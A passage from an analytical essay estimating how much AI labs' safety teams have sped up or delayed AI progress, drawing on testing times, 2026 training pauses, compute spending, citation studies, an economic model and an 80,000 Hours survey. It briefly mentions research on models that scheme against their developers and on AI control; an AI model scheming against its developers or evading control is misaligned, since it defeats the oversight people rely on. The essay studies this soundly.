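Changes in testing time look like more promising evidence, but they may not show how testing affects the pace of research. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a second-hand compilation, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut some safety evaluations from weeks or months to a few days. It lists more than six months of evaluation for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for o3 in 2025. Stronger competition could have made OpenAI both shorten its tests and hurry its research. Testers also had better tools by 2025, and launch dates are a poor guide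 to the pace of research.

The pauses of 2026 have the clearest dates, but there is no unaffected lab to compare with OpenAI. Anthropic paused some training in the same summer, and it disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI could learn more by using its own records to compare projects that stopped with similar projects that continued. That would show how much a pause slowed the work, but not whether the company would have paused without a safety team.

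Labs could also run experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. A lab could similarly introduce a new safety review for a random half of its projects and measure how much longer they take than the other half. This would work for routine checks, but a lab is unlikely to remove its whole safety team for an experiment.

### Unclear categories and unpublished accounts

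Anyone measuring the effects also has to separate safety work from capability work. Some alignment researchers deliberately build small models that misbehave, to study the problem before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the most realistic examples would misbehave for the same reasons as a future dangerous system, using similar abilities. Making an example more useful for safety can therefore mean making the model more capable.

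Different safety goals can conflict too. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks how often training a model to make fewer things up also improves abilities it would need to scheme against its developers, a question that is still open. A company might count such training as safety work, a customer might see a better product, and a researcher worried about AI takeover might see a new danger.

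Gan shows how much this ambiguity can matter in a model where a regulator must decide in advance what share of compute each use gets. If safety work does not advance capability, not knowing how well it works raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 1.1 percentage points in the variants tested. The increase is 7 to 11 points if safety work might also advance capability, because the regulator can no longer tell how much a given amount of safety research will speed AI up.

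The labs' accounts do little to reduce the uncertainty, because they do not report safety spending separately. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between these uses and the rest. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

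If 6% of that $5.93 billion went to safety, safety spending for the half-year was about $360 million. But the 6% figure is from July, after the half-year ended, and the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

The split of compute between research and serving customers can also change quickly. By the estimates Gan collects, research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of total compute from capability research to safety delays the final milestone by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. So an error of two points in a lab's safety share would change the estimated delay by about a week.

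Companies may not want rivals to see such figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies tell governments in confidence how they allocate compute, perhaps with only an industry total published. This would considerably improve the estimate in the compute row, but it would not show what the labs would have done with the chips without a safety team.

### What citations could show

Another approach, suggested by a writer on an online forum, is to count how often alignment researchers and capability researchers each build on a safety finding. If two alignment papers extend a discovery about the inside of a network and two capability papers use it to speed up training, the ratio is one to one. The writer guessed that capability research had about 100 times as many promising leads as alignment research overall, so a project with a one-to-one ratio would still improve the balance.

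That ratio measures the balance between the two kinds of research and is only weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. A project could improve the balance and still make powerful AI arrive sooner. Counting also gives a minor speed-up the same weight as a major one like RLHF.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often capability papers cite safety papers. The closest work, *Whose Safety?* (2026), compares safety research with research on AI ethics. It classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), and 18% on alignment training. About 97% appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues, where capability researchers could easily come across them.

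Only 1.3% of the papers dealt with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. A citation study would therefore cover much of the work that might speed AI up, such as new training methods, but very little of the testing that might hold back a launch. Its results would lean towards the critics' view even if safety teams slowed AI down overall.

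*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that, among papers on the safety of language models, those that introduced a benchmark averaged 31 citations and the others averaged 48. These papers influenced fields as distant as the arts and materials science. The study does not separate citations by people improving models from citations by people making them safer.

A citation doesn't show that a finding is correct, either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers are too few to describe the field, but a count that relied on such claims could trace an effect to a result that nobody had confirmed.

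A better study would check what each citing paper did with the finding. It could follow the approach of *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits individual papers to see whether their tests of older AI systems show what AI can do now. A similar audit could separate capability papers that used a safety technique from those that only mentioned it. This would still miss techniques that labs use without publishing.

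Econometric evidence is just as scarce. Gan comes closest, but the model takes its main inputs from a forecasting group's judgments. It also fails under some plausible assumptions. If the period it covers is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the labs choose the research share Gan assumes.

### Rare events, double counting and recovery

The middle case leaves out unlikely events with very large effects. Suppose safety teams' reassuring presence had a 5% chance of preventing a two-year worldwide halt. On average, the teams would have brought AI forward by 5.2 weeks, more than three times the middle case's delay, even though they would most likely have prevented nothing. If insiders' warnings had a 5% chance of causing such a halt, the average effect would be just as large in the other direction. No such halt has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate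 either chance.

A different problem is that ChatGPT's success could be counted twice, under both technique and reputation. Suppose its release brought AI forward by two weeks and RLHF was responsible for half of that. Entering one week under technique for RLHF and two weeks under reputation for the investors ChatGPT attracted would give a total of three weeks, one more than the release's actual effect. The reputation row in the table therefore leaves out the attention that ChatGPT brought.

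Ordinary sales raise the same problem. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei has said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Outsiders can't tell whether better training or Anthropic's reputation mattered more to a customer, and the customer may not know either.

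The total also depends on when someone measures it, because labs can make up part of a delay and early gains can shrink. The effect in the RLHF entry has had four years to fade, while OpenAI's pauses ended only weeks ago. If half the gains from techniques have already disappeared, the middle case becomes a delay of two and a half weeks. If OpenAI then recovers half the time it lost, the delay shrinks to two weeks.

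In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture objects to relying on such discounts. It disputes the arguments that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same, and that using up an overhang early makes AI safer. Conjecture thinks a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to take a risk, but it doesn't help estimate how much of a past speed-up has lasted.

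### Who makes the estimates

Most people with detailed knowledge of safety teams have worked for a lab or campaigned against one. Christiano was estimating the effect of his own research. Ellen and Elmore want the labs to stop. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but their guesses often stand in for missing data.

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It chose people who it thought would be among the best informed and who it knew held differing views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full without their names.

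The answers fall roughly into three groups:

- Four people were opposed or sceptical by default. One thought that speeding up capabilities hastens the destruction of everything, and that the benefits of such work don't come close to making up for this. Another objected above all to publishing advances or doing anything that draws more companies into the field.
- Five were open to such jobs, mostly with conditions. One thought that a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities would do harm. Another approved of work at a large lab if the person helped rival labs and the public to trust one another.
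- Two thought that it depended on the work. One of them would avoid research that makes training large models more efficient, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards.

These proportions are weak evidence of expert opinion as a whole. 80,000 Hours chose people partly because they disagreed, and half of them did not reply. Four of the 11 who replied (36%) were opponents, but the share among all 22 could be between 18% and 68%, depending on what the other 11 thought. Still, 80,000 Hours thought the answers probably represented the range of views reasonably well.

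The survey was also about capability jobs, not safety teams, although several answers apply to both. One respondent thought safety teams at labs with a bad reputation were probably helpful, while capability teams at labs with a good reputation were probably harmful. Another warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. A third argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world.

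Nobody estimated in weeks how much safety teams speed up or slow down AI progress. The adviser who compared one more researcher with the 6,000 authors at a conference came closest. Another imagined a brilliant insight that brought AGI forward by six months, and an average would hide a rare event like that.

One respondent noticed that people at labs focused on capabilities tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected motivated reasoning and pressure to conform. Because the answers are anonymous, readers cannot check whether respondents who work at labs were less worried about capability jobs than the others.

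The answers are also old. One respondent described OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 safe as still to come, which suggests a date before March 2023. 80,000 Hours also used the answers in its guide to working at AI companies, so the guide and the survey are not independent evidence.
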